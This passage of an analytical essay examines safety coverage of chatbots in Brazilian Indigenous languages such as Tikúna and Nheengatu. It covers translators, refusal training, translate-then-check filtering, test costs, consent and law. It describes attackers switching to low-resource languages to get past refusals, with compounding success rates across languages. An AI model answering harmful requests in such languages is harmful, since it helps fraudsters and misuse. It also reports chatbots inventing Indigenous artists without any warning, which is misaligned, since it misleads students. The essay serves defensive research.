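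Google's stated plans suggest that coverage depends on the number of speakers. When it added 110 languages in 2024, with an average of more than 5 million speakers each, Google (2024) repeated its aim of supporting the world's 1,000 most spoken languages. By Ethnologue's counts, more than 1,000 languages have at least 100,000 speakers, so Tikúna, which has fewer, would not make the list. The Brazilian programme translating the constitution also says it chose the most spoken Indigenous languages, although it included Kaingang and left out Guajajara, which has slightly more speakers.

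Eight languages would be too few to separate these explanations even if their results varied more. The seven Brazilian languages all have the same result, so there is no difference between them for size or status to explain. A better test would compare languages of similar size but different status. Faroese, for example, has about as many speakers as Tikúna, but it is the main language of the Faroe Islands' schools and government, and Kornai singles out the Faroese Wikipedia for its quality. Both NLLB-200 and Google Translate include Faroese.

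This comparison shows that 50,000 speakers can be enough for a language to get support, which fits the prediction. But Faroese speakers are also much wealthier than Tikúna speakers, and Faroese is closely related to Icelandic, which has plenty of text. Isolating the effect of official status would require many pairs of languages matched for number of speakers, speakers' wealth and how much text exists in closely related languages.

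## How coverage can be built, and what limits it

The comparison between language shift and the safety gap fails most clearly on who can change them. Language shift results from many families' choices over generations, and no single person can reverse it, whereas one company can change coverage in its chatbot's next release by collecting Tikúna examples and adding them to its refusal training.

In the Abrams and Strogatz model, languages compete for speakers, so every speaker that Portuguese gains is one that Kaingang loses. Refusal training doesn't require this trade-off, because a chatbot that learns to refuse in Kaingang can go on refusing in Portuguese. A developer can also add coverage after a model is finished by retraining it.

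Because coverage depends on one decision by a developer, it can also be withdrawn. The developer could cover Kaingang in one model and drop it from the next, whereas a language that parents pass on to their children survives without any company's help.

### An open translator for Nheengatu

A small team can add a language with few resources. In October 2026, Carraro and colleagues, five researchers at universities and a Brazilian federal court, released open models that translate between Portuguese and Nheengatu. They trained the models on a parallel corpus (sentences paired with their translations) of about 14,500 pairs.

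The core of the corpus is the Nheengatu version of the federal constitution, which 15 Indigenous translators produced over two years and the Brazilian authorities published in 2023. Carraro and colleagues used the legal numbering to pair each article, paragraph and item with its counterpart in the Portuguese text. Mismatches exposed errors in the printed book, including mislabelled items and a missing block of amendments. Most of the other pairs came from dictionaries, schoolbooks, a collection of grammatically analysed sentences and transcribed conversations.

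The team further trained NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. A run with the smaller version took about 1.3 GPU-hours, or a little over an hour on one of the processors developers use for training. Renting one for that long costs a few dollars.

The model initially scored only about 23 on spoken Nheengatu on chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation. Its score rose by 24 to 27 points after the team added 3,408 pairs. Of these, 1,156 were transcribed speech and the rest were written text, so the team cannot say how much of the gain came from the speech alone.

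Scores for translation into Nheengatu stayed at about 29 points on articles of the constitution that the model had not seen, even with longer training or a model twice the size. One reason is that Nheengatu has few settled legal terms. The largest modern dictionary had a usable match for only one of 54 terms the team still needed.

Forcing the model to use terms from a glossary raised the share of those terms it got right from 63 to 83 per cent. But it also got stuck repeating itself more often, in 8.2 per cent of outputs, up from 1.3 per cent. The translation score barely reflected this, since a perfect translation repeated three times would still get 71.

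Nheengatu's competing spellings are another difficulty. The word for "states" appears in the constitution as *istadu-ita* 63 times and as *istadu-itá* 23 times. Whichever spelling a translator uses will look unfamiliar to some readers, and a keyword filter would have to recognise all the variants.

Nobody has validated an automatic quality metric for Nheengatu, and no speaker has rated the output yet, although the team has prepared a questionnaire. Speakers' ratings could considerably change how good the translations appear. When IBM researchers asked people to judge earlier translators for Nheengatu and Guarani Mbya, the automatic scores often didn't match speakers' judgments of which translations were useful. The October models are good evidence that a small team can build a translator for a few dollars of computing, but not that a safety check could rely on it.

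### IBM's translators and the toxic-text dilemma

The amount of training text does not reliably predict how well a translator will work. In *Exploring Performance Variations*, Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025) trained NLLB-200 on 3,319 Guarani Mbya pairs and 6,699 Nheengatu pairs. On a simpler version of the same score, the Mbya translator scored 40 into Portuguese and the Nheengatu translator 67. Using a model five times the size made almost no difference. When they cut the Nheengatu data, the score fell to Mbya's level only when very little data was left.

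Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that the languages themselves explain much of the gap, since Mbya has more complex verbs than Nheengatu. The Nheengatu test may also have been easier. Its sentences averaged fewer than five words, against six and a half for Mbya, and were drawn at random from the same collection as the training text. Such overlap can raise scores considerably. In Carraro and colleagues' corpus, test sentences that shared a long phrase with the training text scored 80, compared with 64 for the whole set.

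For many Indigenous languages, the largest available text is a translation of the New Testament. *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data* (Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues, 2024) calls this text "culturally toxic" for these communities because missionaries used it in conversion campaigns that often involved violence and abuse. The paper also acknowledges that the text is sacred to many people, including some in these communities.

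Researchers tested what the text contributes by training a translator from Guarani Mbya to English on different material. The table gives its scores on everyday sentences and on Bible verses.

| Training text | Pairs | Everyday sentences | Bible verses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in Mbya | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| New Testament | 6,340 | 20 | 46 |
| Dictionary, stories and teaching texts | 3,155 | 25 | 21 |
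| All of these | 9,495 | 32 | 50 |

A model trained only on the New Testament translated everyday sentences poorly, but leaving the New Testament out of the training data lowered the score by seven points. When Domingues and colleagues read 300 outputs of the best model, they found possible traces of the Bible in 14. Two were obvious. In one, "he killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus". A word filter could catch that, but it would probably miss "once again he washed his feet", which the model produced for a sentence about a foot that got stuck.

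Removing toxic text from a tiny corpus may leave too little to train on. Training on only 500 dictionary pairs lowered the score on everyday sentences to 16, close to that of a model trained on no Mbya. Domingues and colleagues advise against releasing the better translator broadly and leave the decision to the communities.

Developers often remove insults, threats and violence from training text, which could cause a similar problem. A company with billions of English sentences can spare the ones it removes, but a set of 3,000 Tikúna sentences may contain the word for "poison" only once. If developers delete that sentence, a translation model trained on the rest may be unable to translate the word for a safety check.

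### Adding refusal examples directly

The most direct way to extend safety coverage to a language is to train a chatbot on harmful and harmless requests in that language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) does this for 44 languages without hiring people to write the requests, because recruiting native speakers is slow and expensive.

Automatically translating harmful requests is difficult because a well-trained model often refuses to do it. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore had a model remove the harmful words first. For example, a question about making a drug at home becomes a template with a gap in place of the drug. The model translates the template, then fills the gap once with something harmful and once with something harmless, like soap. This produces requests that a model should refuse and very similar ones that it should answer. For some requests,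 the model also fills the gap with local groups, places or events.

They used the material to train four small open models that already had some refusal training. The table shows the models' results, in per cent, on a separate test in up to 60 languages and on a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
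|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models gave harmful answers less often after the training, and the improvement was nearly as large in languages absent from the training as in those it included. In the Abrams and Strogatz model, by contrast, languages compete, and one gains speakers as the other loses them. However, all four models got worse at mathematics, which may reflect the quality of the general examples that the team mixed into the training. Olmo also refused far more harmless requests.

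The method needs a model that can write the language. Neuwinger and colleagues used Gemma 4, and other models did most of the checking. Speakers of 11 languages rated a sample and found it natural. They agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones. If no model can write good Tikúna, Tikúna speakers will have to write the examples or at least correct them.

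Refusal training might not need many examples in each language, since 64 per language were enough to raise refusals considerably in *Low-Resource Safety Failures*. But the models in that study already understood the languages to some extent, and examples of refusals cannot replace that understanding. A study of Hausa, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), found that models learn to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more easily than they learn the language skills to apply that distinction. It recommends that native speakers write the examples themselves.

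### Relying on other languages

Transfer from larger languages takes the least work, because the developer does nothing extra for Tikúna. But refusals learned in English carry over poorly to languages with little text. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that training examples in large languages did not reliably protect smaller languages unless the training also included some text in those languages.

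Related languages have helped translation in Brazil less than one might hope. Carraro and colleagues used the model's internal values for Paraguayan Guarani as a starting point for Nheengatu, but adding Guarani sentences to the training lowered the score slightly. Domingues and colleagues added Bible text from nine relatives of Guarani Mbya before training on the dictionary. Their translator scored 29 on everyday sentences, compared with 32 when the Bible text was in Mbya alone. Refusals may transfer better than vocabulary, but nobody has tested this in these languages. Tikúna also has no known relative that could provide training data.

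### Translating into Portuguese before checking

Running an existing Portuguese filter on translated messages needs no harmful examples in Tikúna, and one translator could serve many filters.

The approach works well in larger languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, compared ways to detect abusive text in 17 languages, including Portuguese. Translating the text into English before checking it beat the best available classifier in 13 of the 16 languages where the classifiers had been trained on a different kind of text. Translation did better in only three of the seven languages where a classifier had been trained on the same kind of text.

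The advantage was smaller when translation was worse and when a language had less text. Amharic had the least text of the languages in the study, but it still had about 280,000 documents in a large web collection, far more than any Indigenous language of Brazil is likely to have.

Some developers already use translation in their tests. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes safety tests in nine languages. Cohere had an automated judge score English translations of the answers for some languages and the original answers for others, depending on which had worked better in a trial.

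In a small language, errors can enter at each step. The system first has to recognise that a message is in Tikúna, or it may send it to the wrong translator. Pinhanez and colleagues built a program to identify seven Brazilian Indigenous languages from their Bible translations. On other kinds of text its accuracy ranged from 37 to 92 per cent, and it did much worse when most of the text was in widely used languages such as Portuguese. The translation then has to preserve what makes the message harmful, and finally the filter has to catch it:

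share caught = share recognised × share translated with the harm intact × share the filter catches

Suppose the system recognises 90 per cent of harmful Tikúna messages, translates 80 per cent of those with the harm intact, and has a Portuguese filter that catches 90 per cent of the harmful text it receives. It would catch only about 65 per cent of the harmful messages (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), although the filter looks good on its own. This calculation leaves out cases where a bad translation happens to trigger the filter anyway.

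Small translation errors can affect safety checks. The Nheengatu translator rendered *asu*, "I went", as "I go", and turned a person's name into "Dad". A check may need the correct tense to tell a threat from an account of a past event, and it needs the name to detect threats against a named person.

Nawal and colleagues measured how translation affects scoring by having a judge rate the same answers before and after translation. The two ratings agreed for 95 per cent of the answers in Haitian Creole, 83 per cent in Swahili and Lao, and 72 per cent in Igbo. The judge rated 76 of the 163 Igbo answers harmful in the original. Translation changed ratings in both directions, with 14 of those 76 becoming safe and 31 other answers changing from safe to harmful. Without an Igbo speaker's verdict, it is unclear which rating was right in each case.

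The translation model may also refuse to translate abusive text, which is the text the filter is meant to catch. *Translate, then Detect* found that Llama 3.1 sometimes did this. Further training on translation made refusals rarer but could make detection less accurate in languages with little text.

A multilingual filter can still pick up translation errors from its training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that such filters are trained largely on machine-translated English examples. *CREST*'s developers, for instance, used GPT-4.1 to translate their examples into most of the low-resource languages.

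For Tikúna today, translating text before checking it is probably the quickest method, and useful mainly as an extra safeguard. Training directly on examples in Tikúna is likely to protect people better once a model reads the language well. Developers need to test in Tikúna to find out whether either method worked.

### What one test in Tikúna would need

The joint exercise by government institutes used 699 requests in most languages, which is a reasonable size for a Tikúna test. If all 699 were harmful and a chatbot refused 90 per cent of them, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level would be:

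1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 699) ≈ 0.022

The true refusal rate would therefore probably lie within about 2 points of 90 per cent. For a single category with 100 requests, the margin would be about 6 points. Narrowing the overall margin to 1 point would take nearly 3,500 requests. The formula covers only the error that comes from choosing requests by chance. Mistranslated requests or careless scoring would add error that a larger test would not remove.

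The test would also need harmless requests, to check that the chatbot understands Tikúna and doesn't refuse everything. Adding 200 would bring the total to 899 requests. The table gives a rough estimate of the work, assuming requests average 25 words.

| Task | Assumed pace | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the requests | 500 words a day | 45 |
| Have a second translator check them | 1,000 words a day | 22 |
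| Have two annotators score one chatbot's answers | 3 minutes per answer, 6 hours a day | 15 |
| Have another speaker settle disagreements | 10 per cent of answers | 1 |

Two translators, two annotators and a fifth speaker could therefore do the work in a combined total of about 83 working days. Each additional chatbot would add about 16 days. The translators could also score answers, but they know what each request was meant to say, so they might overlook a confusing translation.

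The pace of translation is the least certain assumption. The 15 translators took two years to produce the roughly 50,000 words of Nheengatu that Carraro and colleagues matched to the Portuguese constitution. At that pace, the same team would need about 11 months for the 899 requests. Legal text is unusually hard to translate, and the translators probably did not work on it full time, so a Tikúna team should be faster. But it might have to agree on words for things such as phishing or money laundering.

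Money is a smaller obstacle. *All Languages Matter* (2023) translated a safety test into nine further languages and spent 3,000 US dollars on two rounds of professional proofreading, or roughly 12 cents per translated request. The proofreaders came from a commercial company, which is unlikely to have Tikúna translators. But even at 200 dollars a day per person, the Tikúna test would cost about 17,000 dollars, which a large developer could easily afford.

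An automated judge could reduce the cost of later tests, but only after speakers had scored enough answers to check its scores. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends validating judges separately in each language. The forum, an industry body of AI developers, also says that tests about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons need both native fluency and subject expertise. Few chemists speak Tikúna, so a chemist and a Tikúna speaker would probably have to score those answers together.

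The forum proposes tiered coverage, with full testing in some languages and a minimum safety standard for those with little text. It wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages, because attackers can use a language that few people speak. A Tikúna test could therefore be worth paying for even if hardly any Tikúna speakers used the developer's chatbot.

### The speakers and texts that shift removes

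How easily a language can be added late depends on the people who still speak it. Building the Nheengatu translator required the 15 translators of the constitution, the speakers in the recorded conversations, and the people who contributed words and sentences to the dictionaries. The computing took few resources by comparison. As a community shifts to another language, it loses such people and new texts stop appearing, so the comparison between language shift and coverage still partly holds.

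The five people in the estimate make up about 0.01 per cent of Tikúna speakers, but 5 per cent of the speakers of a language with 100. They would have to read and write both languages and have weeks to spare. According to Pinhanez and colleagues, most speakers of the languages with 100 speakers or fewer are elderly, so some of these languages may have nobody who can do the work.

A language can have a lot of written text even when few people still speak it. Pinhanez and colleagues collected 7,351 Bible verses in Paresí, more than twice as many as in Tikúna. Yet in the 2010 census figures they used, only 122 people spoke Paresí at home in Indigenous Lands, compared with 30,057 for Tikúna. A developer could train a model on old texts in a language that hardly anyone speaks any more, and the model might learn to follow harmful requests in it. Testing whether the model refuses those requests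 would still require someone who can read its answers.

Language shift therefore limits coverage much more for some languages than for others. Tikúna, Guarani Kaiowá and Kaingang have more than enough speakers for a test, but they lack a developer willing to pay for one. For the smallest languages, the chance to run a test may disappear within a generation. A developer who waits 30 years could still train a model on today's recordings, but might find nobody to score its answers.

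## What speakers gain and risk, and who decides

A gap in a chatbot's protections can harm two groups. Speakers of a language such as Tikúna may get dangerous or useless answers in their own language. Everyone else is at risk if people can use Tikúna to get around the safeguards. A fraudster in São Paulo or London, for instance, could get help in Tikúna that the chatbot would refuse in Portuguese. The two groups need different things from a developer, and a measure that protects one can hurt the other.

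### Speakers and everyone else

Speakers need a chatbot that understands them and answers well, in addition to refusing harmful requests. The easiest way to fix weak safeguards in a language is to block the language altogether. A chatbot that refused every message in Tikúna would give a fraudster no help, but it would also turn away a parent asking about a child's fever.

An attacker who doesn't speak the language needs only a translator. Google Translate still lacked Tikúna after its 2024 expansion, but a chatbot that had learned some of the language could translate instead.

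An attacker can also try one language after another. If h is the harmful-answer rate in each language, and success in one language is unrelated to success in another, then:

share of requests answered in at least one language = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

With GPT-4's 2023 rates in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, the formula gives 84 per cent. The actual figure was 79, probably because a request that fails in one language is more likely to fail in the others. Without Guarani, the formula gives 81 per cent. Perfect refusals in Guarani would have lowered an attacker's success rate by only about three points, because the other three languages still worked. Guarani speakers, however, would have received no harmful answers.

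A developer worried mainly about misuse should start with languages that its model processes well but in which it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, as happened with GPT-4o mini in Yoruba. Tikúna would become urgent once the model could process it. A developer worried about speakers would improve comprehension first, above all for people who speak no Portuguese.

### Signs of demand

Evidence that speakers want services in their own languages is mostly indirect. Gullino (2026) reports in *Tradução para idiomas indígenas aumenta procura por programa que distribui antenas* that demand for an antenna distribution programme rose after it was translated into Indigenous languages. The increase reached 213 per cent in one town in Mato Grosso do Sul, the state where most of Brazil's Guarani Kaiowá live.

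An increase of 213 per cent means demand roughly tripled, but it could have risen from 10 families to 31 or from 1,000 to 3,130. This is also the highest figure, so the typical town probably saw a smaller increase. Extra publicity or visits may have accompanied the translation and caused part of the rise.

The programme is most likely Brasil Antenado, which gives satellite dishes, receivers and free installation to families on the federal register for social programmes (Imirante, *Brasil Antenado já beneficia mais de 200 mil pessoas no Maranhão*, 2026). The dishes provide television but not internet access, so the increase is evidence that people respond to information in their own language, but much weaker evidence that they would use a chatbot.

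Mato Grosso do Sul is also a place where translation could make a difference. In *(In)Acessibilidade linguística dos Povos Indígenas nos Poderes Estatais e a (ex)inclusão social*, Casadei (2022) describes a lack of rules requiring the state to provide translators or interpreters for Indigenous people there.

Internet access varies widely between Indigenous Lands, which range from Guarani Mbya villages on the edge of São Paulo to remote parts of the Amazon. Satellite internet has reached some of the remote lands, including the Javari Valley near the border with Peru, where the Marubo got Starlink antennas in 2023. Some people already use digital technology in their own language. *Uso de tecnologias digitais para interações em língua Kaiowá* (Pedro, 2024) is a study of this among the Kaiowá of the Panambi-Lagoa Rica land.

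Chatbots are common in Brazilian schools. *O algoritmo que discrimina* (2026), a summary by the Brazilian children's rights organisation Alana, cites a 2024 survey in which 37 per cent of students used generative AI for schoolwork. Among upper secondary students the figure was 70 per cent, and 43 per cent of teachers used it to prepare material. Indigenous schools hardly affect these national averages, but students at an Indigenous school with an internet connection have much the same reasons to use a chatbot as students elsewhere.

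People who speak their own language to an AI assistant may not try again if it doesn't understand them. When Kiado Cruz, a Zapotec researcher in Mexico, spoke Zapotec to an assistant, it apologized for not understanding, according to AIthropology Lab's *Uma língua não é um evento* (2026).

### Fever, suicide and the standard tests

Most tests in use measure whether a model declines harmful requests. None of the five categories in the government institutes' joint exercise is for health advice or suicide, although some jailbreak requests may touch on them. A Tikúna translation of that test would include 100 requests about intellectual property, but it might not include any about a sick child.

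Health advice doesn't fit easily into a refusal test. If a mother asks how much fever medicine to give a baby, a refusal doesn't help her, and a wrong dose could harm the baby. A scorer who looks for insults, crimes or weapons would pass both answers. Catching the wrong dose requires someone who knows the right one, as well as someone who can read the answer. Near gold mines, useful test questions might include which fish are safe to eat, because miners use mercury that builds up in fish.

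Suicide is an especially important case because Indigenous people in Brazil have a much higher suicide rate than the country as a whole, and the Guarani Kaiowá have had some of the highest rates for decades. Many safety tests cover self-harm, but mainly through requests for methods, which a model should decline. A teenager who writes in Kaiowá about wanting to die needs a reply that takes the message seriously and points to someone who can help.

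The standard Brazilian reply gives the number 188, a free helpline whose volunteers answer in Portuguese. For a teenager who speaks little Portuguese, a better answer might also mention the Indigenous health agent, a community member whom the public health service employs in many villages. A translated test probably wouldn't check for this, because a good answer to the English original would name an English-language helpline. Kaiowá speakers and local health workers would have to write down what a good answer contains before anyone could score the answers.

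Such questions also show how the two groups at risk differ. Few outsiders would gain anything from a chatbot's wrong answers in Kaiowá about fever, so a developer that tests only for misuse has no reason to look for those mistakes.

### Errors about Indigenous peoples in Portuguese

Chatbots also make mistakes about Indigenous peoples when answering in Portuguese, and better coverage of Indigenous languages would not fix those mistakes. In *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais*, a study for Instituto Alana, Silva (2025) tested the free versions of seven services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, DeepSeek and two Brazilian ones, Maritaca and Amazônia IA. Silva entered each request five times per service.

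Silva asked for a list, suitable for a school lesson, of one musician from each Brazilian state, then asked for Black musicians and for Indigenous ones. Silva also asked for a lesson plan about careers that included one Brazilian professional as an example.

| | No group named | Black | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about musicians with at least one error | 77% | 87.5% | 98% |
| Different professionals named in 35 answers | 23 | 20 | 8 |

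Even if a service made a mistake on only 5 per cent of entries, about three-quarters of lists with 27 entries would contain at least one, so the regional results are more informative. The error rate for Indigenous musicians ranged from 71 to 83 per cent across regions, while for musicians in general it was 37 per cent in the Southeast and above 50 per cent in most other regions.

Meta AI listed Daiara Tukano, a visual artist, as a musician from Tocantins. It also replied that it had found no Indigenous artist from Amapá or Bahia. In 29 per cent of answers about Indigenous musicians in the North, which includes Amazonas, the service replied that it could not find any. It never gave that reply when the request named no group. A student could easily conclude that the region has no Indigenous musicians.

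The request for Indigenous musicians is harder, since every state has famous musicians but some have few well-known Indigenous ones. Silva did not ask teachers to do the same task, so part of the gap may come from the question being harder. The services have also released newer models since September 2025. Still, inventing an artist is a serious error even when the question is hard, and none of the services warned users that its answer might be wrong.

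The two Brazilian services also made such mistakes, so building a chatbot in Brazil did not prevent them. Refusal training would not help, because nobody would want a chatbot to refuse a request for a list of musicians. Teaching a model Tikúna would not help either if it had learned its facts about the Tikúna from the same Portuguese and English text. It could then repeat those errors to Tikúna children in their own language. Brazilian law has required schools to teach Indigenous history and culture since 2008, and Alana argues that AI tools that distort this material undermine the law.

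### Should a language be in a model at all?

People who consider exclusion harmful usually start with public services. A clinic or court that works only in Portuguese fails those who don't speak it well, and a chatbot could repeat that failure on a larger scale. Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist from Mexico, complains that states accept Indigenous languages in storytelling apps but not in systems for health, justice or administration. She calls it "glottowashing" when an institution only appears to promote linguistic diversity. An example would be a chatbot that could tell a legend in Tikúna but not respond to a suicidal message.

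Aguilar Gil asks whether AI is needed at all, given the water, energy and minerals it uses, and holds that the communities must answer that question, AIthropology Lab reports. She does not conclude that companies should add Indigenous languages to their models. In a newspaper column in October 2026, she wrote that nobody would dispute including these languages if digital technology were a free, collective good. She worries that under present conditions the languages would end up serving a capitalist system.

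Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, rejects the belief that a language revives once an AI has learned it. He thinks it draws attention away from language planning and from passing the language on between generations. He also raises concerns about ownership, arguing that having the language in a system is of no use "if the code is not ours".

These views come from Mexico, and Brazil's Indigenous peoples may disagree with them or with one another. Communities can find out what their members want before anyone builds a model. In May 2026 Rising Voices, a network that supports Indigenous digital activists, brought together fifteen speakers of Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol in Chiapas to discuss whether they wanted to deal with AI, and if so how. AIthropology Lab criticises a UNESCO meeting on AI and living heritage for starting instead with questions about applications that already existed.

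Some Brazilian projects aim for a middle course. Finbow, Storto and colleagues describe PROLIND, which the University of São Paulo and IBM began in 2022 to develop tools such as writing assistants for Indigenous languages. Its stated purpose is to help document and strengthen the languages. A writing assistant for one school needs far less text than a general chatbot, and the community can stop using it.

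### Consent to harmful examples

Refusal training adds another difficulty because someone has to write harmful requests. A worker can write about suicide or ethnic violence anonymously in English, but readers may recognise the writer in a language with a few hundred speakers. The examples could also be among the few texts in the language that outsiders ever see, and some people may consider it dangerous or wrong to put such things into words. As with the "toxic" Bible translations, a community may not want a text used even if it improves a model.

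In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published one standard for such decisions, the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, a signed contract with five Tikúna translators would not be enough, because the Tikúna as a people have an interest in what a company does with their language. The principles are not law, and they don't specify who can represent a people spread across Brazil, Colombia and Peru.

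The timing of consent matters. Suppose a Tikúna assembly refuses to have harmful requests written in Tikúna, and a developer respects this but has already trained its model on Tikúna Bible verses and web pages. The model may then understand harmful requests that it has not learned to refuse, which is the worst outcome for speakers and everyone else. If the assembly could decide before pretraining, it could keep the language out, or allow it on condition that the developer also pays for safety examples and tests.

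Keeping a language out of a model is difficult. To exclude Tikúna, for example, a developer would have to find the Tikúna text in an enormous web collection, and programs that identify Brazil's Indigenous languages are still unreliable. People can also paste a dictionary into a chat. So even if a careful developer respects a community's refusal, some model may still learn the language.

A people could also agree to some uses and reject others. For example, speakers might write requests for a private test but forbid the developer to publish or train on them, or they might agree to write only a few dozen training examples. Consent to one use should not count as consent to others. Someone who translates the constitution into Kaingang for the federal programme has agreed to help people read the law, and a developer who wants to train a chatbot on that translation should ask for separate consent.

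### Convention 169 and the archaeology contest

In 2002, Brazil ratified Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a treaty on Indigenous and tribal peoples. It requires governments to consult these peoples when considering laws or administrative measures that may affect them directly. The aim is to reach agreement, but the convention does not generally give a people a veto.

Federal prosecutors read the duty to consult broadly. In a dispute over a potash mine on Mura land, they took the view that consultation has to come before the decision, be free, informed and in good faith, and take place in the people's own language if necessary, according to Anota Manaus. The Mura have a consultation protocol, which sets out how outsiders should consult them. Other peoples could include rules about language data in their protocols.

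The duty falls on the state, so it is of limited use against a company. If the health ministry bought a chatbot for Tikúna villages, the purchase could well count as an administrative measure that directly affects the Tikúna. But if a company in California trains a model on Tikúna web pages, no Brazilian official has made a decision, so the Tikúna would need another legal argument, perhaps from copyright or data protection, or a new law.

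In May 2025 OpenAI invited people to enter a contest to search for unknown archaeological sites in the Amazon using its models. In *Unpacking OpenAI's Amazonian Archaeology Initiative*, Regattieri (2025) writes that the materials included satellite images, laser scans of the terrain, colonial documents and Indigenous oral histories, and calls the contest product development disguised as public participation.

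Brazil's archaeology society, SAB (2025), objected that OpenAI had not mentioned consulting the communities whose territories people would study. It holds that Convention 169 requires consultation even for the use of remote-sensing data, and it warned that data about these territories could endanger people whose lands are already under threat. By the same reasoning, the fact that a text is public would not be enough to justify every use of it. The case for consultation is stronger for maps, though, because a map of a hidden site can lead looters to it, while a collection of Tikúna sentences rarely exposes anyone in that way.

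Federal prosecutors decided in July 2026 to investigate OpenAI over the contest, according to *MPF decide investigada dona do ChatGPT por 'caça ao tesouro' na Amazônia* (Bonin, 2026). *'Colonialismo científico' sobre povos originários* (Schanner, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, attributes the inquiry to fears of looting and illegal trade in artefacts. If that is right, the inquiry is mainly about heritage and may never address consent to data use. It is also only an early step towards any ruling.

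Prosecutors have also linked AI to the convention through environmental licensing. MPF, the federal prosecutors' office, reports that specialists and prosecutors at a seminar on AI infrastructure and mining called for licensing to guarantee that traditional communities are consulted. This covers the land and minerals that AI uses, where the state issues a permit, but does not address the use of text.

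### The AI bill and the rules for children

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. Alana still described it as a bill in July 2026. Alana says the bill makes the full protection of children a principle but has no specific articles on protecting them or on racial discrimination by algorithms. Alana mentions no provision on Indigenous languages, but its account focuses on children and race, so the omission is only weak evidence that the bill has none.

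Rules already in force may matter sooner. Alana points to the ECA Digital, a law that protects children online, and to Decree 12.880 of 2026, which requires generative AI services to assess risks and adopt safeguards against manipulating children or harming their development. A company could try to meet these duties by testing only in Portuguese. If regulators asked for evidence in every language a company lists as supported, a developer that advertised a chatbot in Tikúna would have to test it with Tikúna speakers. Some companies might respond by not listing Tikúna.
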